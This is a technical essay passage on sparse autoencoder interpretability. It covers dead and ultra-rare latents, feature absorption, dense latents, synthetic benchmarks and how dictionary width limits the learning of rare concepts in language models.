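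*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives a reason to expect this trade-off. Suppose a layer represents 6,000 concepts and the SAE has 10,000 latents. If each concept gets one latent, the remaining 4,000 can either stay dead or duplicate others. A remedy that makes every latent fire would then lower the dead count by creating duplicates.

This argument assumes a fixed list of concepts, which nobody has for a real model. Spare latents could also divide a concept into finer ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that begin with a capital "L". A split like that is often harmless, since both latents are easy to identify.

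Another weakness of the dead count is that it weights all latents equally. If all the latents in a dictionary of 16,000 contributed equally, any ten would supply about 0.06% of the total activation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that the ten most frequently firing latents supplied a median of 7.8% across the SAEs it covers, and over 30% in some of them. The latents with the largest shares also tended to be harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. Even a dictionary with no dead latents may therefore be at its worst in the latents that matter most to its reconstructions.

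### How one latent absorbs part of another

A subtler failure occurs when one concept implies another. The word "short" begins with S, so a latent for "short" can also encode the first letter, and the latent for "starts with S" can then fail to fire on that word. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

Chanin and colleagues demonstrated it with four artificial concepts at right angles to one another and an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty. Concept A occurred on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then changed the data so that concept B, still on 5% of inputs, occurred only together with A. The latent for A stopped firing whenever B was present, and the latent for B pointed along the sum of the directions for A and B.

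This solution lowers the sparsity penalty. On an input that contains both concepts at strength 1, separate latents each need a value of 1, so the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single latent whose direction lies halfway between the two can reconstruct the same input with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about $1.4\lambda$. The reconstruction is equally good, L0 falls from 0.40 to 0.35, and no latent is dead, but the latent for A now does not fire on a fifth of A's occurrences.

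The "short" example comes from an SAE trained on Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. One latent detects tokens that start with S fairly well (F1 score of 0.81), but it doesn't fire on "short". Another latent, for variants of that word, fires instead. To test whether this second latent carries the missing information, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the activations, to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount of the direction to the reconstruction.

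The model also uses this information. When Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent to zero, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter, and no other latent had nearly as large an effect. The effect disappeared once they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. This is a problem for anyone who revives dead latents to get a larger working dictionary, because the revived latents may be specific ones that absorb parts of more general ones. The measured rates are probably too low, since they include only cases in which the main latents did not fire at all and one other latent clearly dominated. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, describes many partial cases, where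 the main latent still fires weakly and other latents make up the difference.

### A test with known concepts

Researchers can't directly check whether a dictionary with fewer dead latents has found more of a language model's true concepts, because nobody has a list of those concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to allow this check on artificial data.

Its standard dataset has 16,384 concepts, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. Their base frequencies follow a power law, from 40% of samples down to 0.05%. About two-thirds of the concepts belong to trees. A child concept can occur only with its parent and never with a sibling, just as a dog can be a poodle or a golden retriever but not both. The concepts also have random correlations. To make a sample, the program chooses which concepts occur, gives each a strength, scales their directions by those strengths,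 and adds them to a constant offset. An average sample contains 34 concepts.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples, using five designs, a range of L0 values and five random seeds. There are four times as many concepts as latents, so a shortage of concepts can't explain any dead latents.

BatchTopK keeps the largest pre-activations across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between samples. A Matryoshka SAE is a BatchTopK SAE trained to reconstruct the input from only its first 128, 512 or 2,048 latents, as well as from all of them. This encourages the early latents to represent common, general concepts. Matching pursuit chooses latents one at a time. At each step, it picks the latent whose direction best fits the part of the input that is still unexplained, then subtracts that latent's contribution.

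Two scores measure concept recovery. One pairs latents with concepts and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. The other averages the latents' F1 scores as detectors of their closest concepts.

| Design | Dead latents | Reconstruction | Concept recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | None in any setting | Best | Poor |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | No problem if $\lambda$ rises gradually | Poor | Poor |
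| JumpReLU | Few | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| BatchTopK | More at an L0 of 15 | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Matryoshka | Most at an L0 of 15 | Poor | Best |

Someone who chose a design by its dead count would have picked one of the worst at recovering concepts and rejected the best. (The ReLU design did win on cosine similarity in one variant of the data, where concept strengths varied widely.)

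Matching pursuit reconstructs well partly by using overlap between the concept directions. With enough overlapping directions to combine, it can fit an activation without finding the concepts that produced it. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap by packing the concepts into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit's explained variance rose while both recovery scores fell.

This result is a warning about reconstruction error and L0 as well as the share of dead latents. *REINS* (2026), which uses SAEs to steer language models, describes the quality of its SAEs with these three measures. For the larger of its two models, the error averaged 11.0% and the dead share 0.60%, at an intended L0 of 128. These are good figures, but matching pursuit would also do well on all three. Gao and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which an SAE with $k=1$ and unlimited latents could have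 a latent for every possible direction and reconstruct everything perfectly without having found any structure.

The dead count was more informative within a single design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first trained Matryoshka SAEs with the standard AuxK loss, which trains dead latents on the residual left by the whole dictionary. This is a poor target for a dead latent among the first 128, because those latents have to reconstruct the input without the other 3,968. They then changed the loss to train each dead latent on the residual left by its own group and the groups before it. This produced fewer dead latents and better SAEs, especially at low L0.

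Some of that gain may come from how the F1 score is averaged. A latent that never fires detects none of its concept's occurrences, so every dead latent lowers the average. The cosine similarity score doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the latents' directions.

The increase in dead latents at an L0 of 15 may also result from too much sparsity, since an average sample contains more than 30 concepts. At higher L0, the latents detected more of their concepts' occurrences but also produced more false positives. No design did well on both measures, and the best average F1 score was about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the known answers reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common concepts.

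The count also depended on the size of the test. Many of the "dead" latents at low L0 did fire occasionally, so a much larger test would have lowered the count without any change in the SAEs. The benchmark's data contain no concepts that occur only once in millions of tokens, so it can't show how well a low dead count predicts the recovery of concepts that rare.

### Latents that fire too often

A latent that fires on far too many tokens is also alive. In February 2024, Anthropic described an attempt to prevent shrinkage by replacing the L1 penalty on a latent's value $f$ with

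$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bf),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants. Near zero, this penalty rises with slope $A$, just as an L1 penalty with $\lambda=A$ would. It then levels off, and by $f=3/B$ the slope is only about 1% of $A$. Weak activations still face pressure toward zero, but strong ones face almost none.

On the standard measures, the new SAEs offered a better trade-off between L0 and how much of the model's performance they preserved, often by a wide margin. But their latents were much harder to interpret. Anthropic traced this to a larger number of frequently firing latents, the most frequent of which fired on over 10% of tokens. Varying both constants and making small changes to the architecture didn't solve the problem, and Anthropic set the method aside.

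The cause remains unclear. If the weak pressure on strong activations fully explained the frequent latents, a large enough penalty should have eliminated them, but Anthropic did not see this happen.

It is tempting to treat all such latents as failures, but some of them represent real signals. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tests whether training creates dense latents, those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, or whether the model's activations call for them. The experiment used layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B:

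1. Train a TopK autoencoder and find its dense latents.
2. Remove from every activation the part that lies in the subspace spanned by those latents.
3. Train a new autoencoder on what remains.
4. As a control, repeat steps 2 and 3 with an equal number of latents that are not dense.

With both 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the autoencoder trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the control still learned many. This suggests that dense latents aren't merely a by-product of training, which should have produced them even without that subspace. Their number also settled within about the first 100,000 training steps and didn't fall with longer training.

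This is good evidence that some signal in the activations is present on a large share of tokens. A stricter control would remove a subspace with the same amount of variance, because the dense latents probably account for more variance than an equal number of other latents. The test also can't show that each dense latent matches one concept, since several latents could span the right subspace while each mixes the signals within it.

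The researchers therefore looked for the functions of individual latents. Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that can vary in both directions. Some of the pairs have recognisable roles:

- In early layers, some latents track how far the current token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph.
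- At layer 25, the activation of one pair closely follows how uncertain the model is about the next token. Removing one latent's direction from the activations changed that uncertainty.
- A fifth of the dense latents at layer 25 raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter.

These and the other identified roles cover less than half of the dense latents, and the researchers suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparser concepts. The frequent latents in Anthropic's tanh experiment may also have included real signals, since Anthropic judged them by their interpretability and reported no retraining test. Penalising every dense latent would give a tidier histogram but could remove information the model uses.

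### What to report beside the dead count

The dead count should come with its window and the cutoff for firing. The following measures can reveal problems that it misses.

| Measure | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Number of live latents, L0 and reconstruction error | Too few working latents, too little sparsity or a poor fit |
| The language model's loss when reconstructions replace activations | Missing information that the model needs |
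| The whole density histogram | Clusters of very rare or very frequent latents |
| Each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent | Near-duplicates |
| Absorption rate | Latents that are silent on part of their concept |
| Interpretability weighted by each latent's share of the activation | Poor latents among the most heavily used |

The cosine similarity should keep its sign. Otherwise, the opposite pairs that represent one quantity would look like duplicates.

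Counting how many "dead" latents fire in a second test is also useful. Chaudhry and colleagues track this recovery rate during training, as the share of latents silent in one window that fire in the next. During training, a latent may recover because its weights have changed. In a finished SAE the weights are fixed, so a latent that fires in the second test was rare all along. With two windows of 10 million tokens, a latent with a density of $10^{-7}$ that is silent in the first has a 63% chance of firing in the second.

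The share of dead latents is a particularly bad target for optimization because it is easy to lower without improving the SAE. Deleting the dead latents from a finished SAE reduces the share to zero and leaves every reconstruction on the tested data unchanged. Training a narrower dictionary often lowers the share too. By this measure, the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary ranks above the largest, even though the largest has about 11 times as many live latents.

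Raising $k$ also tends to leave fewer latents dead, but too large a $k$ can make the dictionary worse. In the GPT-2 autoencoders of Gao and colleagues, many latents fired very often when $k$ was 512, close to the 768 dimensions of the activations. The best single latents became worse at detecting known concepts, and removing a latent affected the model's predictions less selectively.

It is therefore safer to use the dead count to rule out failed runs and to choose among the rest by other measures. Training loss alone is not enough. Anthropic chose its April 2024 recipe by training loss, but acknowledged that a lower loss was not what it ultimately cared about.

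## Is the cluster of ultra-rare latents an artifact of training?

The cluster is almost certainly an artifact of training in the dictionaries where Bricken and colleagues discovered it. They called it an artifact in 2023 but could not explain how training produced it. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda then found a similar cluster in another model, along with a result that seemed to contradict Bricken and colleagues. In February 2024, Anthropic proposed an explanation that fits both findings.

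### Telling the cluster from ordinary latents

Ideally, every latent would end training either meaningful or completely dead, but those in the cluster near a density of $10^{-7}$ were neither. In the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, only 292 of the 4,096 latents belonged to the cluster, while 168 never fired on 100 million examples. But Anthropic later wrote that most latents in very wide dictionaries ended up in the cluster, which made it hard to train larger dictionaries.

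In small experiments, a gap in the histogram often separated the cluster perfectly from the interpretable latents. In dictionaries with many latents and a strong L1 penalty, the two groups overlapped. Bricken and colleagues could still separate them by adding each latent's bias $b_i$ to the dot product $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$ of its encoder row and its dictionary direction.

The dot product $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$ should be about 1 for a latent that works. If the activation contains the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ with strength $s$, this adds $s\,\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$ to the pre-activation, and the decoder outputs that multiple of $\mathbf{d}_i$, so a dot product of 1 reproduces the original strength. Ordinary latents have dot products close to 1, while those in the cluster are spread widely around zero. A latent with a dot product of zero adds $\mathbf{d}_i$ to the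 reconstruction without detecting whether the activation contains it.

A working latent's encoder row and dictionary direction don't have to be parallel. Among Nanda's ordinary latents, the median cosine similarity between the two was only 0.5. At that angle, an encoder row of length 2 and a dictionary direction of length 1 still have a dot product of 1.

The latents in the cluster also had large negative biases, which lower their pre-activations on every token, so they fire only on inputs unusual enough to overcome the bias.

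### Thousands of latents with the same encoder direction

Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) describes an SAE with 16,384 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer language model. About 60% of the latents formed a separate peak at densities below $10^{-4}$, and these did not seem interpretable. In the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, only 7% of the latents were in the cluster, although both dictionaries had eight latents per neuron. Nanda thought his simpler resampling, which gave rare latents new random weights, might explain the difference.

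The two clusters also lay at very different densities. Most of Nanda's cluster fell between $3\times10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, a range in which Bricken and colleagues found mostly meaningful latents. A density cutoff that isolates the cluster in one dictionary would therefore remove meaningful latents from another.

Nanda compared the encoder row of each latent in the cluster with the cluster's average row. The cosine similarity was above 0.95 for 97.5% of the latents, whereas two random directions in 2,048 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within 0.05 of zero. These latents therefore responded to nearly the same direction in the input, and Nanda found one input on which 95% of them fired.

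However, their dictionary directions had almost nothing in common. This makes little sense if the latents are useful, because thousands of latents that detect the same signal would need only one dictionary direction. Random directions also largely cancel when added together. If 9,300 latents each add a random direction of length one, the sum has a length of only about 96.

Nanda could not work out what the shared encoder direction meant. The inputs that activated it most had no obvious theme, and edits that seemed to preserve a text's meaning lowered the activation. The direction wasn't concentrated on a few neurons and had no clear connection with the average activation or unusually large activations.

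Removing the whole cluster had little effect. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations, the language model kept 92% of the benefit of its MLP layer with the cluster and 91% without it. This is limited evidence that the latents are useless, because even perfect detectors of rare concepts might hardly affect a score averaged over all tokens. Each latent in the cluster had a density below $10^{-4}$, so the roughly 9,800 of them together contributed fewer than one active latent per token on average.

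### Why agreement between seeds looked like evidence of something real

Nanda trained a second SAE from a different random seed, and a cluster with the same encoder direction appeared. The cosine similarity between the two clusters' average rows was 0.96.

An accident of initialization would not repeat so exactly across seeds. Nanda guessed that the direction reflected something true about the model, and in the comments on the post he called the agreement "by far the weirdest result". *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) later found that latents that recur across seeds tend to be easier to interpret, though there are many exceptions.

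But both SAEs also had the same training data, loss and architecture. Although their agreement rules out chance as the source of the direction, the direction could still come from a fault that this way of training produces every time.

Another of Nanda's experiments pointed toward such a fault. He trained an SAE whose weights had to stay orthogonal to the shared direction, and a new cluster formed around a different direction. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found the opposite for dense latents, which mostly did not return after the researchers removed their subspace from the activations. The two tests differ somewhat, because Nanda constrained the SAE's weights and left the activations unchanged. Still, if the cluster existed only to represent one signal in the model, blocking that signal probably would not produce another cluster like it.

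### How failed latents could end up alike

Anthropic's explanation starts from latents that never found a useful dictionary direction:

1. When such a latent fires, it doesn't improve the reconstruction enough to pay for the L1 penalty, so training pushes its activation down.
2. These pushes drive its weights on most of the language model's neurons toward zero.
3. Some neurons are only weakly active across the whole dataset. The SAE subtracts the bias $\mathbf{b}_d$ from its input, so what it receives from each of these neurons is a nearly constant, nonzero value.
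4. A weight of the opposite sign turns this constant into a negative contribution on every token. Training can therefore silence the latent by strengthening these weights as well as by lowering its own bias.
5. The constants are the same for every latent, so all the failed latents acquire nearly the same encoder direction.

Write $c_j$ for the constant input from a weakly active neuron $j$. The pre-activation is then approximately

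$$z_i\approx\sum_{j\ \text{other}}w_{ij}(x_j-b_{d,j})+\Big(b_i+\sum_{j\ \text{weak}}w_{ij}c_j\Big),$$

and everything inside the large brackets acts as a bias. Suppose that 100 weakly active neurons each supply a constant of 0.1. If Adam moves the latent's bias and all these weights by the learning rate $\eta$, the bias alone lowers the pre-activation by $\eta$, and the weights lower it by another $10\eta$. The weights could thus do most of the work of silencing the latent.

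This explains why the direction recurred across seeds. A new SAE trained on the same model receives input from the same weakly active neurons, so its failed latents stop firing in the same way. Nanda was right that the direction depended on the model, but the direction reflected which neurons were weakly active and did not have to represent any concept.

According to Anthropic, ordinary latents also put similar weights on the weakly active neurons. They point in different directions because they also have large weights on other neurons. Latents in the cluster have little besides the weights that all latents share.

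The explanation also accounts for the random dictionary directions. Training changes a latent's dictionary direction only when the latent fires, and Nanda reset the weights of latents with a density below $10^{-5}$ every 120 million tokens. Such a latent had fired fewer than 1,200 times since its last reset and had no consistent signal to learn from.

The same mechanism could produce the cluster that formed after Nanda blocked the original direction, though Anthropic's note does not discuss that cluster. For example, three weakly active neurons might have constant inputs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the failed latents might give all three the weight −1. The weights 1, 0 and −1 are orthogonal to that pattern but still contribute $0.1-0.3=-0.2$ on every token, so blocking the original direction leaves other directions that can keep latents from firing.

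Some of this is still conjecture. Anthropic presents the pattern of weights as an observation and the training process behind it as a hypothesis. It also describes the weakly active neurons as few in number, which is hard to square with Nanda's finding that the direction was not concentrated on a few neurons. (He was studying a different model, and "few" might still mean a hundred.)

A cleaner test would be to train the same SAE with and without the subtraction of $\mathbf{b}_d$ and compare the encoder rows of the rarest latents. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe dropped the subtraction, and under 1% of latents were dead, but the recipe changed so much else that this result doesn't isolate the effect of the subtraction.

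### Are ultra-rare latents still dying?

Anthropic's account explains why failed latents point in the same direction, but not why they still fire. A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that they are still in the process of dying. A latent's weights change only when it fires, so they change more slowly as it fires less often.

A simple model shows how slow this can be. Suppose that each firing lowers the latent's density $p$ by a small fraction $\kappa$. Over $n$ tokens the density then follows

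$$\frac{dp}{dn}=-\kappa p^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{p}=\frac{1}{p_0}+\kappa n ,$$

where $p_0$ is the starting density. After a while $p$ is close to $1/(\kappa n)$, so each tenfold drop takes ten times as many tokens as the last. If $\kappa$ is 0.1%, a latent reaches a density of about $10^{-7}$ after 8 billion tokens, the length of the run by Bricken and colleagues. It would need another 92 billion to reach $10^{-8}$. (I.e. the latent is useless throughout, and its density mostly reflects the length of the run.)

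The value of $\kappa$ here is only an illustration, and Adam's momentum would complicate the dynamics, but the hypothesis makes predictions that don't depend on these details. The density of a useless latent should keep falling as long as training continues, so longer training should shift the cluster toward lower densities and turn more of it into dead latents. Bricken and colleagues did find that more of the cluster became dead latents with longer training.

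Nanda's run fits less well with the idea that these latents are slowly dying, because a dying latent should not become more active. The densities in the cluster started to rise at around 1.6 billion tokens. They crossed $10^{-5}$, the level below which his code reset latents, and by 2 billion tokens most had reached their final range between $3\times10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$.

One possible cause is the bias $\mathbf{b}_d$, which keeps changing during training. If it changes by $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$, the pre-activation of each latent changes by $-\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta}$. The encoder rows in the cluster are nearly parallel, so this would move the whole cluster in the same direction. The cluster could then rise while remaining a separate peak, as Nanda observed.

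Another possible explanation is a bug in Nanda's code, which was supposed to keep every dictionary direction at length one but never reset the lengths. A latent with a longer direction can make the same contribution with a smaller value, which reduces its L1 penalty and makes firing more likely to lower the total loss. Neither possibility explains why the rise began so late.

As a test, the commenter proposed exempting a random sample of these latents from resetting and tracking their densities. Freezing $\mathbf{b}_d$ in half the runs would also show whether its movement causes the rise.

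When Nanda later trained SAEs on a two-layer model, he found few ultra-rare latents, and most of these SAEs had truly dead latents instead. The latents may have died faster in this model, but he had also switched from training on the MLP's neurons to training on its output, so it is unclear which change mattered.

### Does the explanation apply to dictionaries without an L1 penalty?

Anthropic concluded that the cluster was another result of the L1 penalty killing latents before they learned a useful direction. By 2025, most people training SAEs preferred BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty, according to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*. But *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* still reports many rarely firing latents across several SAE designs.

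Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of the density in their TopK dictionaries roughly followed a single bell curve, with no second peak. Their SAEs still subtracted a bias from the input, so failed latents could in principle have stopped firing in the same way.

The missing peak doesn't show that removing the L1 penalty was enough, because these SAEs also used AuxK. AuxK acts on any latent that has been silent for 10 million tokens, so, as Gao and colleagues point out, $10^{-7}$ is in some sense the minimum density. They also measured densities on only 15 million tokens. A latent with a density of $10^{-8}$ would have an 86% chance of not firing in such a sample, so a peak that far to the left would be almost invisible.

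A form of slow death may occur under TopK as well. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the published dictionaries of Gao and colleagues and found latents that fired less than expected. Its explanation is a vicious circle, in which a latent that fires less gets fewer updates, becomes less useful and then fires even less. It calls a latent "dying" if it meets two conditions:

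- It is among the 25% of latents that fire least.
- Its density is below 60% of what a fitted Zipf curve, a power law relating density to rank, predicts for its rank.

This is a reasonable mechanism, but the definition can't be used to establish that a latent is in decline, because it only uses densities from a finished dictionary. The shortfall could also occur because the logarithm of the density follows a bell curve, which would put the rarest latents below a fitted power law whether or not they are dying. Densities from a series of training checkpoints would be much better evidence of decline.

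Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments on artificial data are stronger evidence that nearly dead latents can form without an L1 penalty. Their BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs had such latents at low L0, though neither type uses an L1 penalty. Their ReLU SAEs, which do use one, avoided these latents when the penalty rose gradually over the first third of training.

The shared encoder direction may not carry over. Simon and colleagues found that a large mean activation can silence latents in TopK SAEs, which resembles Anthropic's account because a constant part of the input again acts as a negative bias. But most of those latents are dead from the start, so their encoder rows get no gradient and remain random. These rows tend to point away from the mean, but they are not nearly parallel to one another. Checking the cosine similarities between encoder rows would therefore help distinguish latents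 that training silenced from latents that were dead from the start.

JumpReLU dictionaries could have an artificial cluster for yet another reason. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe replaces the L1 penalty with

$$\lambda_S\sum_i\tanh\big(c\,f_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\big),$$

where $c$ is 4 and a reasonable default for $\lambda_S$ is 20. When a latent fires weakly, this pushes its pre-activation down with a strength of about $\lambda_S c=80$, times the length of its dictionary direction. On every token where the latent is silent, the pre-act loss pushes the pre-activation up with a strength of $\lambda_P=3\times10^{-6}$, times the same length (assuming that the code applies the loss to the pre-activation, as Anthropic very probably intended). For a latent that contributes nothing to the reconstruction, the two pushes balance at a density of about

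$$p\approx\frac{\lambda_P}{\lambda_S c}=\frac{3\times10^{-6}}{80}\approx4\times10^{-8}.$$

This rough estimate leaves out Adam and the reconstruction error. If it is approximately right, useless latents in these dictionaries would settle at about one firing per 25 million tokens instead of dying or becoming common. A detector of a very rare concept could also have that density.

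## Can a dictionary learn concepts that are truly rare?

A large dictionary can learn some very rare concepts. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, a concept that appears by name about once in 12 million tokens had a roughly even chance of having a latent. That frequency is close to the density of the ultralow-density cluster, so low density alone can't show that a latent is an artifact. Learning much rarer concepts takes many more latents and far more training data.

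There are probably many rare concepts to find. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item is $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. If concepts follow the same law and the most common one occurs on a tenth of all tokens, about 90,000 concepts have densities between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, and 900,000 have densities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. Each group accounts for about 0.23 occurrences per token, so the rarer group matters as much collectively.

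Wider dictionaries contain rarer latents. Bricken and colleagues saw this up to their largest size, and *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, reports the same shift. By itself, the shift is weak evidence that wider dictionaries learn rarer concepts. *Llama Scope* used $k = 50$ at every width, so the average density had to fall as the dictionary grew.

The concepts that the new latents represent are better evidence. A single "San Francisco" latent in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary corresponds to two latents in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) credits Leask and colleagues with a similar distinction between novel latents, which capture information that a smaller dictionary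 missed, and reconstruction latents, which refine information it already captured.

Common training targets can discourage rare latents. *Llama Scope* treats about 10% of latents silent over 100,000 tokens as satisfactory, though it allows for more in larger SAEs. Most latents with a density of $10^{-6}$ would be silent over that many tokens, so an SAE tuned to meet the target can have few latents that rare, whether or not those latents detect anything.

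### Which concepts got a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet?

Templeton and colleagues tested this directly, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods. They chose concepts with an unambiguous one-word name and a wide range of frequencies. The test for each concept went as follows:

1. Give the model a short prompt that names the concept, and find the five most active latents on the last token.
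2. Have Claude write an explanation of what each of those latents responds to.
3. Have a person judge whether any explanation specifically picks out the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the latent detects.

Elements that appear often in the training text almost always had a latent, while rare ones did not. Larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts. Within each dictionary, the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent was similar in all four categories, and slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. That is roughly one mention in 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million tokens for the three dictionaries. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the three curves nearly coincided.

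Zipf's law would produce this pattern. If a dictionary covers the $D$ most common concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to $1/D$. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to cover a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

The measured frequencies come from searching for each name between two spaces. This overcounts the metal lead, for example, because the word "lead" usually means something else. The test also does not directly show interpretable latents at a density of $10^{-7}$, because it measures the frequency of names. A latent for a city may fire on several tokens around the name or on descriptions that never use it, so its density can be well above the name's frequency.

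The cause of the pattern is also uncertain. The SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude 3 Sonnet's. A rare element might lack a latent because the SAE was trained on too few examples of it, or because the model itself never formed a clear direction for it.

In the largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, even though Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them.

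A dictionary with no latent for a rare concept may still carry the information. A latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A missing borough latent therefore means that no single latent represents that borough, but the reconstruction may still distinguish it from other boroughs.

### The "dark matter" argument

In July 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic suggested that most of a model's concepts may be too rare for any SAE to find. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude could answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there, and a neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places. By this reasoning, the model has at least 100 times as many concepts as the dictionary had found, and the missing ones are correspondingly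 rarer.

Olah called truly rare concepts the "dark matter" of interpretability, because researchers might see their effects without being able to observe them individually. They might include directions that store a single memorised passage. He expected each rare concept to matter less than a common one, and left open whether a much more efficient form of dictionary learning could find them.

The argument is good evidence that Claude stores many rare facts, but weaker evidence that each has its own direction. A model could represent a particular coffee shop by combining directions for coffee, a neighbourhood and the words of the shop's name. No dictionary of any width would then find a direction for that shop.

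If the directions do exist, learning them would take a very large amount of data and compute. Templeton and colleagues point out that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept, the training data has to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of steps, so a dictionary with 100 times as many latents would need 100 times the data and 10,000 times the compute.

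### How many examples does a rare latent get?

In Bricken and colleagues' 8-billion-token run, a latent with a density of $10^{-7}$ fires about 800 times, or about once every 1,200 steps. At $10^{-8}$, it fires about 80 times.

There is no established figure for how many firings a latent needs to learn its direction, but a simple model gives a rough lower limit. Suppose that someone already knew which tokens contain a concept and averaged their activations. If the concept contributes a length $s$ to an activation of length one, and everything else varies independently around zero, the average of $n$ examples has an expected cosine similarity to the true direction of about

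$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+(1-s^2)/n}} .$$

The table applies this to 8 billion tokens, for a fairly strong concept ($s=0.2$) and a weak one ($s=0.05$).

| Density | Firings | Steps between firings | Similarity, strong concept | Similarity, weak concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 8,000 | 120 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 800 | 1,200 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 80 | 12,000 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 8 | 120,000 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

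On these assumptions, 8 billion tokens contain enough information to learn a concept with a density of $10^{-7}$, or a strong concept with a density of $10^{-8}$. An SAE will do worse than the table, because it has to discover which tokens belong together while its other latents are still changing.

Experiments suggest the practical requirement may be much higher. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared their latents with those of an SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both had cosine similarities above 0.7 with those of the same latent in the larger run. In a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the share of recovered latents rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction at 25 million tokens was already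 close to that of the 500-million-token SAE.

That SAE had about 16,000 latents, with at least 80 active per token, so the average latent fired at least 24,000 times even in the shortest run. If most directions are still unsettled after 24,000 firings, 800 seems too few to settle one.

But the comparison may exaggerate how much data a latent needs. SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds also learn different latents, so a latent can lack a match even when the data contains enough examples. The number of updates each SAE received is also unclear. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimization steps fixed and used each activation only once, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed batch size of 2,048. If the short runs had fewer steps, part of the difference comes from less training. Ghosh and colleagues also don't break the results down by density, which would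 be the most useful next step.

A dictionary can fail to learn rare concepts even when it has enough latents for every concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on artificial activations built from 3,200 directions. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all the directions when they were equally common. When their frequencies varied, every SAE design tested recovered only the most common ones. Adding latents alone may therefore not be enough to learn rare concepts in a real model.

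### How an SAE divides its latents among concepts

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among concepts. If concept $i$ has frequency $p_i$ and gets $n_i$ latents, the SAE should minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_i n_i=N ,$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on an occurrence of concept $i$. This assumes that each latent serves a single concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space. Superposition and absorption both violate these assumptions, so the model is a simplification.

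The simplest kind of concept is either present at a fixed strength or absent. Its loss is 1 without a latent and $\lambda$ with one, and further latents don't help. The first latent therefore saves $p_i(1-\lambda)$, and the best solution gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common concepts. This agrees with what Templeton and colleagues found. (In a real model, strength matters too. A concept twice as strong contributes four times the squared error, so it can compete with weaker concepts that are up to four times as common.)

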